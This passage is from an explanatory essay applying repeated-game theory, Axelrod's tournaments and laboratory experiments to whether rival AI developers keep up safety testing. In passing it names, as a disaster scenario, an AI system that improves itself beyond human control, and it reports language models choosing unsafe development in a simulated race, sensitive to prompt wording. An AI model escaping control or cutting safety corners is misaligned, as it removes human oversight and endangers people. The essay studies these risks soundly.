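Another reply is that a reckless winner may lose the prize in a disaster. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the winner loses everything this way, a V of 1,000 falls to 700. In the testing example, this raises the largest d that restraint can withstand only from 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points. The risk of disaster restrains a developer more when its own corner-cutting would cause the disaster, but a company can lose only what it has, and the prize may be worth many times that.

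The danger can still stop a race completely if rivals see each other stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, backward induction leads both firms to stop once the danger is high enough, because each knows that its rival would follow suit.

Competition still leads the firms to accept a higher hazard than one firm would alone. In an example where each firm's share of the profits depends on its lead, a firm whose rival never started would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43 per unit of time, while two active rivals may continue until it reaches 0.8.

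The result also depends on trust, though sometimes a little is enough. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, so if firms keep racing, disaster comes after one unit on average. A joint stop is worth about eight and a half times as much as racing for ever. If its rival would learn of the stop immediately, a firm gains by stopping first even if it sees only a 5 per cent chance that the rival is rational and would follow. If both firms are sure of each other's rationality, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. The margins are this wide because disaster is so close. Stopping is worth less compared with racing when the danger is smaller or more distant.

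Two other models have much bleaker outcomes. One is *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which firms may race even for a prize with a negative expected value. Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A firm that stays out would still suffer a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

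Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, makes a similar argument about the United States and China. In Tan's model, both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so it cancels out when each side compares moving first with letting the other do so. The danger therefore doesn't slow the race, although ordinary investment theory predicts that investors will wait when the outcome is extremely uncertain. Smaller accidents don't slow it either, because the prize for winning remains.

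The disagreement with *Racing to Ruin* is largely about what happens after one firm stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops leads its rival to stop too, which removes the danger. In Dziuda's model, a firm expects its rivals to carry on, so dropping out wouldn't save it. The one-shot argument is therefore strongest when rivals can't see restraint or respond to it in time, even if everyone fears the same disaster.

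Commitment can partly replace repeated interaction. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Tan concludes that the race will halt only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and calculates how much private liability that would take. A court can't collect damages after a catastrophe that ends everything, so developers would have to pay in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance or a deposit they lose if inspectors find that they skipped tests.

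### Self-improvement and the size of a lead

People who take the one-shot argument seriously respond that, even with many releases, a small lead could grow until it became decisive if AI systems increasingly design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

If two developers follow the same path three months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19 per cent more capable than its rival, and no release is decisive. Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 3. The leader is still only about 19 per cent ahead after its first doubling, but less than a year later, after its fifth, it is almost five times as capable as its rival. The gap in time is still three months, about as much as a developer might save by skipping several rounds of testing.

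Developers have less reason to cut corners when they don't know which round will be decisive, and self-improvement also weakens this protection. A developer sees how much its newest model speeds up its own research before anyone outside does, so it may realise that the next model will be decisive while its rivals still think they are in an ordinary round. If it then sprints without their knowledge, they can't punish it.

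This answer depends on progress continuing to accelerate. Amodei observes that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, but that is compatible with either accelerating or steady progress. Research also needs chips and time for experiments, which could keep the doublings from getting shorter. Rapid self-improvement would also make the prize less attractive, even as it made it easier to win. Fudenberg and Koh give as one of their starkest examples of disaster an AI system that passes an unknown threshold and improves itself beyond human control. A developer that believed this could happen would expect a larger lead but a smaller chance of surviving to use it.

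### When a longer future makes conflict worse

In the cases discussed so far, a longer shadow of the future has either strengthened restraint or had no effect. Political scientists and economists who study war have found two reasons why it can also weaken it.

James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach. Rivals have to choose an agreement before they can keep it, and they usually disagree about the terms. The longer they will live with those terms, the more valuable good terms are, so each side has more reason to hold out and hope that the other gives in.

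Suppose the two developers both want to test but disagree about who will pay for the inspectors. The firm that gets its way will earn 3.5 points a round and the other 2.5. Until one gives in, both skip their tests and earn 1. In the equilibrium where the two firms behave alike, each gives in at a random moment, at a rate that makes its rival indifferent between waiting and giving in. If they discount the future by 10 per cent a round, they take about 3.3 rounds on average to agree. If they discount it by only 1 per cent, they take about 33. Patience makes their agreement easier to keep, but it also means they skip tests for longer before they reach it.

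Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas gave the second reason in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000). They argued that rivals who understand each other perfectly may still fight, even though fighting uses up resources and they could divide the spoils peacefully. A victory today can weaken the loser for years, so the winner needs fewer resources to compete with it later. The more the rivals care about the future, the more that advantage is worth.

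Suppose two rivals divide 10 points a round equally and each spends 3 of its 5 points on defending its share. Peace is worth 2 points a round to each. If they fight instead, both get nothing in the current round, and the winner of an even contest takes all 10 points in every later round and needs no defence. Fighting is better for both whenever δ is above 0.4. At a δ of 0.9, peace is worth 20 points to each and fighting is worth 45.

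A decisive lead in AI would be a victory of this kind, and that changes the prize calculation. V was a fixed number there, so raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 would lift the largest d that restraint could withstand from 1.6 to 19.6 percentage points. But lasting dominance pays the winner in every later round. If it is worth v a round from the next round on, then V is δv/(1 − δ), and the condition for restraint becomes

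(T − R)(1 − δ)/δ + dv ≤ R − P.

A v of about 111 gives the same V of 1,000 when δ is 0.9. Raising δ to 0.99 now lifts the limit on d only from 1.6 to about 1.78 percentage points, and even more patience can't lift it above 1.8. This is because a more patient developer fears a breakdown of restraint more, but also wants the prize more, in almost the same proportion.

Reducing what the loser stands to lose may therefore discourage corner-cutting more than extending the interaction would. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side keeps receiving something it would lose by cheating. When the rewards of supremacy are high, however, whether the two sides can avoid a race depends on how far the laggard is behind.

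## Axelrod's tournaments and the computer studies that followed

A developer seldom knows its rival's strategy, and the theorems give no guidance when it doesn't. Axelrod proved that when δ is high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. Skipping tests in every round is the best reply to a rival that never tests, but it does badly against grim trigger. Axelrod invited people to submit strategies as computer programs and played the programs against one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma to find out which did well against a mixture of opponents.

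### The two tournaments

The first tournament had fourteen entries, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Matches lasted 200 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated with each other earned 600 points each, and two that always defected earned 200 each. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won with an average of 504 points. It was the simplest program entered. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's last move.

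Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect before the last couple of rounds. The eight nice entries averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged only 401. Grim trigger, entered by James Friedman, came seventh. After a single defection it defected for the rest of the game, even against programs that would have gone back to cooperating. Friedman's folk theorem relies on the same punishment. A program even more forgiving than tit for tat, one that defects only after two defections in a row, would have won with 532 points. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample, but nobody entered it.

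*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the results of the first before writing their programs. This time they did not know which round would be the last. Under the rules, each match had a 0.346 per cent chance of ending after any round, equivalent to a δ of about 0.997. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, ranging from 63 to 308 rounds, and used them for every pair.

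Tit for tat won again, averaging 434.7 points to the runner-up's 433.9. Unbroken cooperation would have earned 453. The sample program from the first tournament came only 24th, because some new entries exploited its slowness to retaliate. One of them, Tester, defected every other round against any opponent that didn't retaliate. But Tester finished 46th, because tougher opponents retaliated.

### Winning without beating anyone

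Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It ends each match having defected either as often as its opponent or one time fewer, so it either ties or finishes 5 points behind.

Suppose two players use tit for tat, two others always defect, and each plays the other three for 200 rounds. The defectors beat the tit-for-tat players 204 to 199 in every match. But the tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each when they play each other, while the defectors earn only 200 each when they play each other. Tit for tat therefore averages 333 points per match, and constant defection averages 203.

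Tit for tat helps a firm that cares about its own profit, but not one that needs to finish ahead of its rival. This is why conditional safety failed in the short races that Han and colleagues modelled.

Axelrod credited tit for tat's victories to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first. It is provocable, so opponents gain little by defecting against it. It is forgiving, so a run of mutual defection can end. It is also clear, so opponents can learn that they score better by cooperating. Some of the cleverer programs were so complicated that their opponents could not distinguish them from random play and stopped trying to cooperate. A developer could make itself clear by announcing in advance how it would respond if a rival skipped testing.

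Axelrod also simulated a long series of tournaments in which successful programs became more common. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs, but died out after they did. Tit for tat was the most common program after 1,000 generations.

### How much patience tit for tat needs

When everyone already plays the same strategy, such as tit for tat, Axelrod calls it collectively stable if a newcomer can't do better by playing something else.

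Tit for tat reacts only to the last round, so the newcomer faces the same choice after each defection, to cooperate or defect again, and the same option is better every time. The only plans that might beat constant cooperation are therefore always defecting and alternating between defection and cooperation.

Always defecting earns T once and P ever after, as it does against grim trigger, so tit for tat deters it when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Alternating earns

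T + δS + δ²T + δ³S + … = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

Constant cooperation earns R/(1 − δ), which is at least as good when R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Tit for tat has to deter both plans, so it is stable when

δ ≥ max[(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)].

With the usual payoffs, the two fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3. Grim trigger needs only 1/2 because it never forgives a defection. At a δ of 0.6, a developer facing tit for tat gets 7.8 points by skipping its tests every other round and 7.5 by always testing.

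Tit for tat's threat is also less credible. If both developers play it and A skips once, B is supposed to retaliate. A will then retaliate in turn, and the two will take turns skipping for ever. With δ at 0.9, B expects 26 points from retaliating and 30 from letting the offence pass.

Constant defection is collectively stable at any δ, so cooperation needs some way to begin. Axelrod proposed that it could start with a small group of tit for tat players who often meet one another. With δ at 0.9, tit for tat earns 30 points against itself and 9 against a constant defector, while defectors earn 10 from each other. The group's members do better than the surrounding defectors if about 5 per cent of their dealings are with one another. A group of defectors can't displace tit for tat in the same way, because they earn so little from each other.

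### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's best-known example comes from the First World War and draws on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' diaries and letters. On quiet stretches of the Western Front, small units faced each other for long periods and often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. Commanders suppressed open truces and court-martialled several soldiers, but unspoken truces survived. Some of these began at mealtimes, when both sides were fetching rations, and others in bad weather.

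Each side showed the other that it could retaliate. German snipers fired at cottage walls until they had cut a hole, and units often answered an attack two or three times over. British gunners in one sector fired at the same target at seven every evening so the Germans could keep clear. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and the departing soldiers explained the understanding to their replacements.

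The truces broke down when headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches. A senior officer could not tell whether a soldier was aiming to miss, but a raid produced prisoners or casualties, so nobody could fake one. Raids provoked more raids. The two sides still expected to face each other the next day, but the men in the trenches no longer decided how to respond. A safety team could be in a similar position if its managers can easily check how fast it approves models but not how well it tests them.

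The example depends on Axelrod's assumption that soldiers gained by killing enemies who were holding their fire, because this weakened the other side before any future battle. Soldiers who saw no such gain were not in a prisoner's dilemma and did not need the threat of retaliation to hold their fire.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

During one truce a salvo landed near the British lines, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Programs playing tit for tat have no way to apologise. If one defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they alternate defections until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to constant defection. Even if mistakes are very rare, over a long enough match the two programs spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, so each averages 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual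 cooperation.

The danger had already appeared in the first tournament, where a program called Joss played tit for tat but defected unprovoked about 10 per cent of the time. In one match, two of these defections locked Joss and tit for tat into mutual defection from round 26 onwards. Joss won by 241 to 236, but each could have scored 600 by cooperating throughout.

In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied generous tit for tat, which forgives some defections at random. It should forgive as often as it can without making defection profitable. An opponent that defects once gains 2 points (T − R) and loses 3 points (R − S) if the player retaliates, so retaliating two times in three is just enough to deter a very patient opponent. If 1 per cent of moves are mistakes, two players who forgive one defection in three average about 2.97 points a round.

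Nowak and Sigmund proposed another solution in 1993, win-stay, lose-shift. A player repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. After a mistake, two players using this strategy both defect once and then return to cooperation. It did better than tit for tat in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, but it is a poor deterrent in the testing example. A developer that always skips its tests gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds against it. That averages 3, the same as testing, and the 5 comes first, so any developer that discounts the future at all would rather skip.

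Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the original programs with mistakes in 1 per cent of moves. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. The test is a little unfair to the contestants, many of whom would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected mistakes.

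### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. A player using an extortion strategy might, for example, fix their own gain above the punishment payoff of 1 at three times their opponent's.

One such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after both defected. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.73 points and the opponent 1.91. The opponent can reduce the extortioner's score by defecting, but this also lowers its own score, so it does best by always cooperating.

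The folk theorems allow lopsided arrangements in which one developer does most of the safety work, and the other can use extortion to impose one. But extortion works only on a rival that adapts. Two extortioners end up defecting against each other forever, and a rival that thinks ahead may hold out until the extortioner gives up.

Extortion has also done badly in tournaments, where many opponents don't adapt. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, report that no strategy of Press and Dyson's type ranked near the top of a tournament with more than 200 entrants. When Knight and colleagues added some of these strategies and others to Axelrod's second tournament, tit for tat came fourth. The winner was related to the extortion strategies but generous, giving its opponent the better deal.

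### How much depended on the entrants

The economist Ken Binmore criticised the more extravagant claims for tit for tat in his review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, published under the same title. His main objection is that tit for tat's success depended on which programs people happened to enter. The four-player example shows how easily the result can change. If two players who always cooperate join the two tit-for-tat players and the two defectors, constant defection averages 522 points and tit for tat only 440, because the defectors take 1,000 points from every match with a newcomer.

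In 2004 a team from Southampton University exploited this weakness in an anniversary tournament. It entered 60 programs that could recognise one another, and most of them sacrificed their own scores to help a few. The team's programs took the top three places.

Knight and colleagues ran the second tournament 25,000 times to test how robust the original result was. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the time, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. When they added one to four newer strategies, tit for tat still won 61 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the number added. But in a tournament of 272 strategies, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, which came 16th.

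Computers had trained eleven of the top sixteen strategies in that tournament. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes their training against a large collection of existing strategies. The trained strategies later met many of the same opponents in tournaments, so their success depended partly on which other strategies were entered.

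So that their results wouldn't depend on one set of entrants, Glynatsi and Knight ran 45,686 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. In those without mistakes or random endings, tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the rankings. A 2024 version of the study, written with Marc Harper, kept Axelrod's advice to reciprocate but recommended being nice only when mistakes are absent or matches are long. It dropped his warnings against envy and cleverness, and advised players to be a little envious and to adapt to how cooperative the others are.

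### From programs to firms

The simulations show which strategies do well against which populations, but their rules favour reciprocity more than the conditions of AI development probably will. Matches in Axelrod's second tournament averaged 151 rounds, which would take about 38 years if each round were a model release and developers released one every three months. When Glynatsi and Knight let matches end at random, strategies that mostly defect came to dominate once the chance of ending after each round reached about 10 per cent. Under Axelrod's stability condition, tit for tat remains stable when that chance is as high as one in three, but the condition assumes that everyone else already plays tit for tat.

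The programs also received each other's moves immediately. Some tournaments included mistakes, but these were random, whereas a developer that skips its tests may work hard to hide the fact.

Both players in these tournaments also had the same payoffs. Grim trigger can restrain even a weak developer that gets only 2 points when both firms test, if that developer is patient enough. Under tit for tat, the second fraction in Axelrod's condition becomes 3/2 for that developer, so no amount of patience is enough. The weak developer would rather skip testing every other round and average 2.5 points.

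Finally, a program could cooperate with one opponent while punishing another, which a developer that releases the same model to everyone can't do.

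## Experiments with people and language models in repeated games

Axelrod's programs followed their programmers' instructions. People may be less patient than the folk theorems require, or more trusting, and many never work out what a strategy would earn them. Economists can choose the payoffs and discount factor of a repeated game and pay people to play it in a laboratory.

Experimenters can't run a game forever, so they end it at random. After each round, they use a die or a computer to determine whether there will be another. Because a session lasts only an hour or so, impatience hardly matters, and the chance of another round serves as δ. If that chance is three in four, the game lasts four rounds on average (1/(1 − δ)), but players never know during a round whether it is the last.

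### Random endings and fixed endings

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978 and found that a longer expected future raised cooperation only a little. But the subjects played against a preset strategy instead of one another, and their pay was not proportional to their points.

Pedro Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, reported a more careful test with 390 students in Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round to decide whether the game continued, and the chance of continuing was zero, one half or three quarters. In the other half, everyone knew the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths of the random games. No two students met in more than one game. If people cooperate only because they expect a long game, the two kinds of session should give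 the same results.

Once the students had some practice, 46 per cent cooperated in the first round of a random game with an average length of four rounds, compared with 35 per cent in a game of exactly four. In the fourth round, 35 per cent cooperated in the random game and 11 per cent in the fixed one, and 11 per cent is about the rate in single-round games. Across all rounds of the random games, cooperation rose from 9 per cent when there was no chance of another round to 27 per cent when the chance was one half and 37 per cent when it was three quarters.

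Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. The threshold for grim trigger, (T − R)/(T − P), was 0.54 with one set and 0.45 with the other, so with δ at one half, lasting joint cooperation was an equilibrium only with the second. Both students cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds with the second set and in 3 per cent with the first. Cooperation was therefore more common where the formula allowed it, but even there the students missed most of the gains from cooperating.

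### Why an equilibrium is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people much more practice. Each of 266 New York University students played between 23 and 77 repeated games, changing partners at random after each one. The temptation payoff was always 50, the punishment payoff 25 and the sucker's payoff 12, while the reward for joint cooperation and the chance of another round varied.

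The fourth column of the table shows how much trust cooperation required. It gives the lowest probability of a partner playing grim trigger, rather than always defecting, at which grim trigger is the better choice.

| δ | Reward for joint cooperation | Lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium | Trust required | Players who cooperated in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 0.72 | No amount is enough | 10% |
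| 0.50 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in five of the six cases, but the rate of cooperation in those five ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. Differences in the trust required explain much of that range. The differences between cases also grew with practice. The share of students who opened with cooperation fell from 29 to 6 per cent over about 110 rounds of play when cooperation was not an equilibrium. The share fell from 31 to 22 per cent when cooperation was an equilibrium but required more than 50 per cent trust. It rose from 47 to 71 per cent when cooperation was an equilibrium and required less trust, although three of the nine groups in those cases ended with less cooperation than they began with.

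The sucker's payoff S doesn't appear in the threshold for grim trigger, but it does affect the trust required. If a developer that tests alone in the testing example loses 10 points instead of getting nothing, the threshold for δ stays at one half. With δ at 0.9, however, the developer must now believe there is at least a 41 per cent chance that its rival will play grim trigger, up from 6 per cent. Limiting what a careful firm loses in the round when it discovers that its rival was careless could therefore greatly encourage restraint, although the folk theorems don't show this effect.

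*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), pooled 15 experiments with 2,415 people. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of players opened with cooperation where it was an equilibrium and 14 per cent where it was not. Even with the same δ of 0.875, 86 per cent cooperated in one experiment and no more than 35 per cent in another, where the loss from being exploited was about ten times as large relative to the gains from cooperation. Most of these people came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, but the main results hold without them.

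The survey also found that a longer future raises cooperation much less among inexperienced players, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI developers will restrain one another. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 in a typical game would increase first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a player's first repeated game, 39 points in the seventh and 61 points in the fifteenth. Students learned how much a long future mattered by finishing one game and starting another. AI developers can learn from release to release, and from the history of other industries, but they can't finish the whole contest and begin again with a new partner, so their position is closest to the first game, where a longer future made the least difference.

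It isn't clear that more accurate expectations would increase cooperation. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they thought the other player would do and found the answers generally accurate, so a player who refuses to cooperate may have judged the other players correctly.

Random endings have not always produced more cooperation than fixed ones. In an experiment by Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues, described in the survey, people decided how much to contribute to a common fund. They contributed no more when the ending was random than when it was fixed, although contributions fell more steeply towards a fixed ending.

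### Known last rounds

Backward induction implies that nobody should cooperate in a game of known length. Results from five experiments with 340 people seemed to conflict on whether players learn this. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses those experiments and reports a new one.

In the older experiments, hardly anyone cooperated in the last round once they had some practice. First-round cooperation was close to zero in two-round games and low in four-round games, but it rose with practice in games of eight or ten rounds, which looks like the opposite of what backward induction predicts.

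Embrey and colleagues found that players learned in two ways at once. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a simpler plan of cooperating as long as the other player does until some chosen round, and defecting from then on. The plan removes many early defections, so cooperation rises at first. But once players have adopted it, they start defecting earlier from one game to the next. In long games the first effect can hide the second for a long time. Embrey and colleagues also simulated much longer experience, using their estimates of how each person learned, and found that some cooperation survived in the games that favoured it most.

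Length mattered mainly because a longer game makes cooperation more valuable. In the new experiment, two games of different lengths that required the same level of trust produced similar rates of cooperation in the first round.

Two developers that both knew which model would be their last might therefore keep testing for several releases before either stopped. This comparison probably overstates how long they would continue, though, because the last round in these experiments carried no decisive prize.

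### Moves that go wrong

In all the games so far, each player saw exactly what the other had done, and nobody defected by accident. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber introduced errors in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), an experiment in which a player's intended move was sometimes switched at random to the other one. In the version without errors, 86 per cent of people opened with cooperation. In the noisy games where cooperation was still an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not punish a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after a punishment. This fits the computer studies in which generous tit for tat outperformed the original once players made mistakes.

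Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette studied noise in what players observe about a rival's conduct, rather than in the moves themselves. They gave players only an imperfect public signal of each other's conduct, and cooperation fell as the signal became noisier, as Green and Porter's theory of price wars would suggest.

### People in an AI race

Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a finishing line. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people online to play it in pairs, each running a company in a race for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did.

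The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. After every round, each player could see the rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk.

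Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

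The researchers added the group with a 10 per cent maximum after seeing the first results. Its members chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups in a simple comparison. But the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for the players' backgrounds. South Africans, for example, made up 69 per cent of the added group, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent maximum and 43 per cent of the group with a 90 per cent maximum. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people respond to the level of danger at all.

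The prize goes to whoever is ahead, even by half a step, which helps explain their indifference. At the two higher risks, a pair that is always safe does far better than a pair that is always unsafe. But in a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole 100 points instead of half and adds only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, raising the player's expected total from 59 to about 99. The rules reward a small amount of corner-cutting very heavily, as they did in the short races that Han and colleagues had modelled.

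After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 of the players. These results are exploratory and need confirming in a new experiment. In the clearest pattern, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development roughly doubled if the rival had just been unsafe, which is like going from an even chance to two in three. This is what tit for tat would produce, and it suggests that unsafe play can spread from one rival to the other. But the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance in the researchers' preregistered model, which allows for lasting differences between pairs.

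The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is only just significant, and it isn't significant if the regression omits the player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate has the opposite sign, with leaders slightly more likely to be unsafe.

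One of the rules also gives players who are behind a reason other than fear to be unsafe. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 points a round without danger. In reality, a developer that trails its rivals can still have an accident.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race, usually against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk.

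| Player | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Each figure for a model comes from only ten races. Pham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 separately, and it was more extreme than any of these models. It was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

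Players can make unsafe choices at similar rates but respond differently to their rivals. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict each player's next choice and measured how heavily it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight in predicting people's choices but 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, although their overall rates of unsafe play were almost the same. Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe much less often than people, at 22 per cent, but the rival's last move carried 51 per cent of the weight in predicting its choices. A race between copies of GPT-5.4-nano therefore can't show how retaliation would work between people.

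Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not part of the comparison with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. When they told it the consequences of each move, its unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent, though the margins of error overlap. Presenting the same game with a different story changed its rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points. Larger models might do better, but the comparison with people didn't include such a quiz.

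Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues gave the models descriptions of the company's executive with six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk appetite had made no difference. If a company let a language model decide when to cut a test short, the wording of its instructions could influence that decision more than anything its rival had done.

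### Changing the chance of another round for a model

Pham and colleagues kept the chance of ending at 20 per cent throughout, so their races can't show whether a longer future makes a language model more cooperative. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros varied that chance in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger. The models often mentioned the likely length of the game in explaining their moves, but did not all draw the same conclusion from it. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, OpenAI's kept cooperating even where this hurt them badly, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive.

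In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, an older model, never cooperated again after a single defection, much like the grim trigger strategy. According to Pham and colleagues, the paper also found that a model coordinated better and scored higher if it had to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. A model can apparently recognise a pattern in its rival's play and still fail to act on it. Pham and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Saptarshi Pal and colleagues, in which models' strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma changed with the payoffs and the wording.

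These differences make it risky to generalize about how language models play repeated games. They also mean that a result for one model may not hold for the next version, whereas the students in New York in 2005 behaved much like those in Los Angeles a few years earlier.

### Students, strangers and companies

The sums in these experiments are small. In one of Dal Bó's games, a student who cooperated while the other defected gave up 12.5 cents. The New York students took home about $26 on average, and the most anyone in the AI race could earn was £7. Multiplying every payoff by a million would leave the thresholds for δ unchanged, because they depend only on ratios of payoffs. But people might not behave the same way at higher stakes, and no experiment can put a player's company or career at risk to find out.

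Experimenters also keep players anonymous, so that nobody cooperates to protect a friendship or a reputation. This isolates the effect of repetition, but it leaves out much of what could affect cooperation between AI developers, whose managers know one another, can talk, can invite inspectors in, and can hold grudges. Results from anonymous players could therefore understate or overstate how much such firms would cooperate.

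Players in the AI race experiment could harm only themselves, so the results don't show whether people would take more or fewer risks when others could be harmed. Someone who would gamble with £2 of their own might refuse to gamble with other people's lives, but a company might gamble more readily if most of the damage would fall on outsiders.

A student who defects in these experiments also stays in the game long enough to be punished. In a company, the manager who approves a release without full testing may have collected a bonus and changed jobs before any rival responds. That manager's discount factor could be far lower than the company's, whereas in the experiments the two are always the same.

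## Cartels: how long rivals hold to agreements no court enforces

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to raise prices, limit output or divide up customers. Cartels harm buyers, and American and European law now bans nearly all of them. But they are the best-documented case of companies giving up an immediate profit because they expect to keep dealing with one another. The sums are far larger than in any laboratory experiment, and no court will enforce the agreement. Any member could gain by secretly selling a little below the agreed price, much as a developer could gain by skipping a test.

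### How long cartels last

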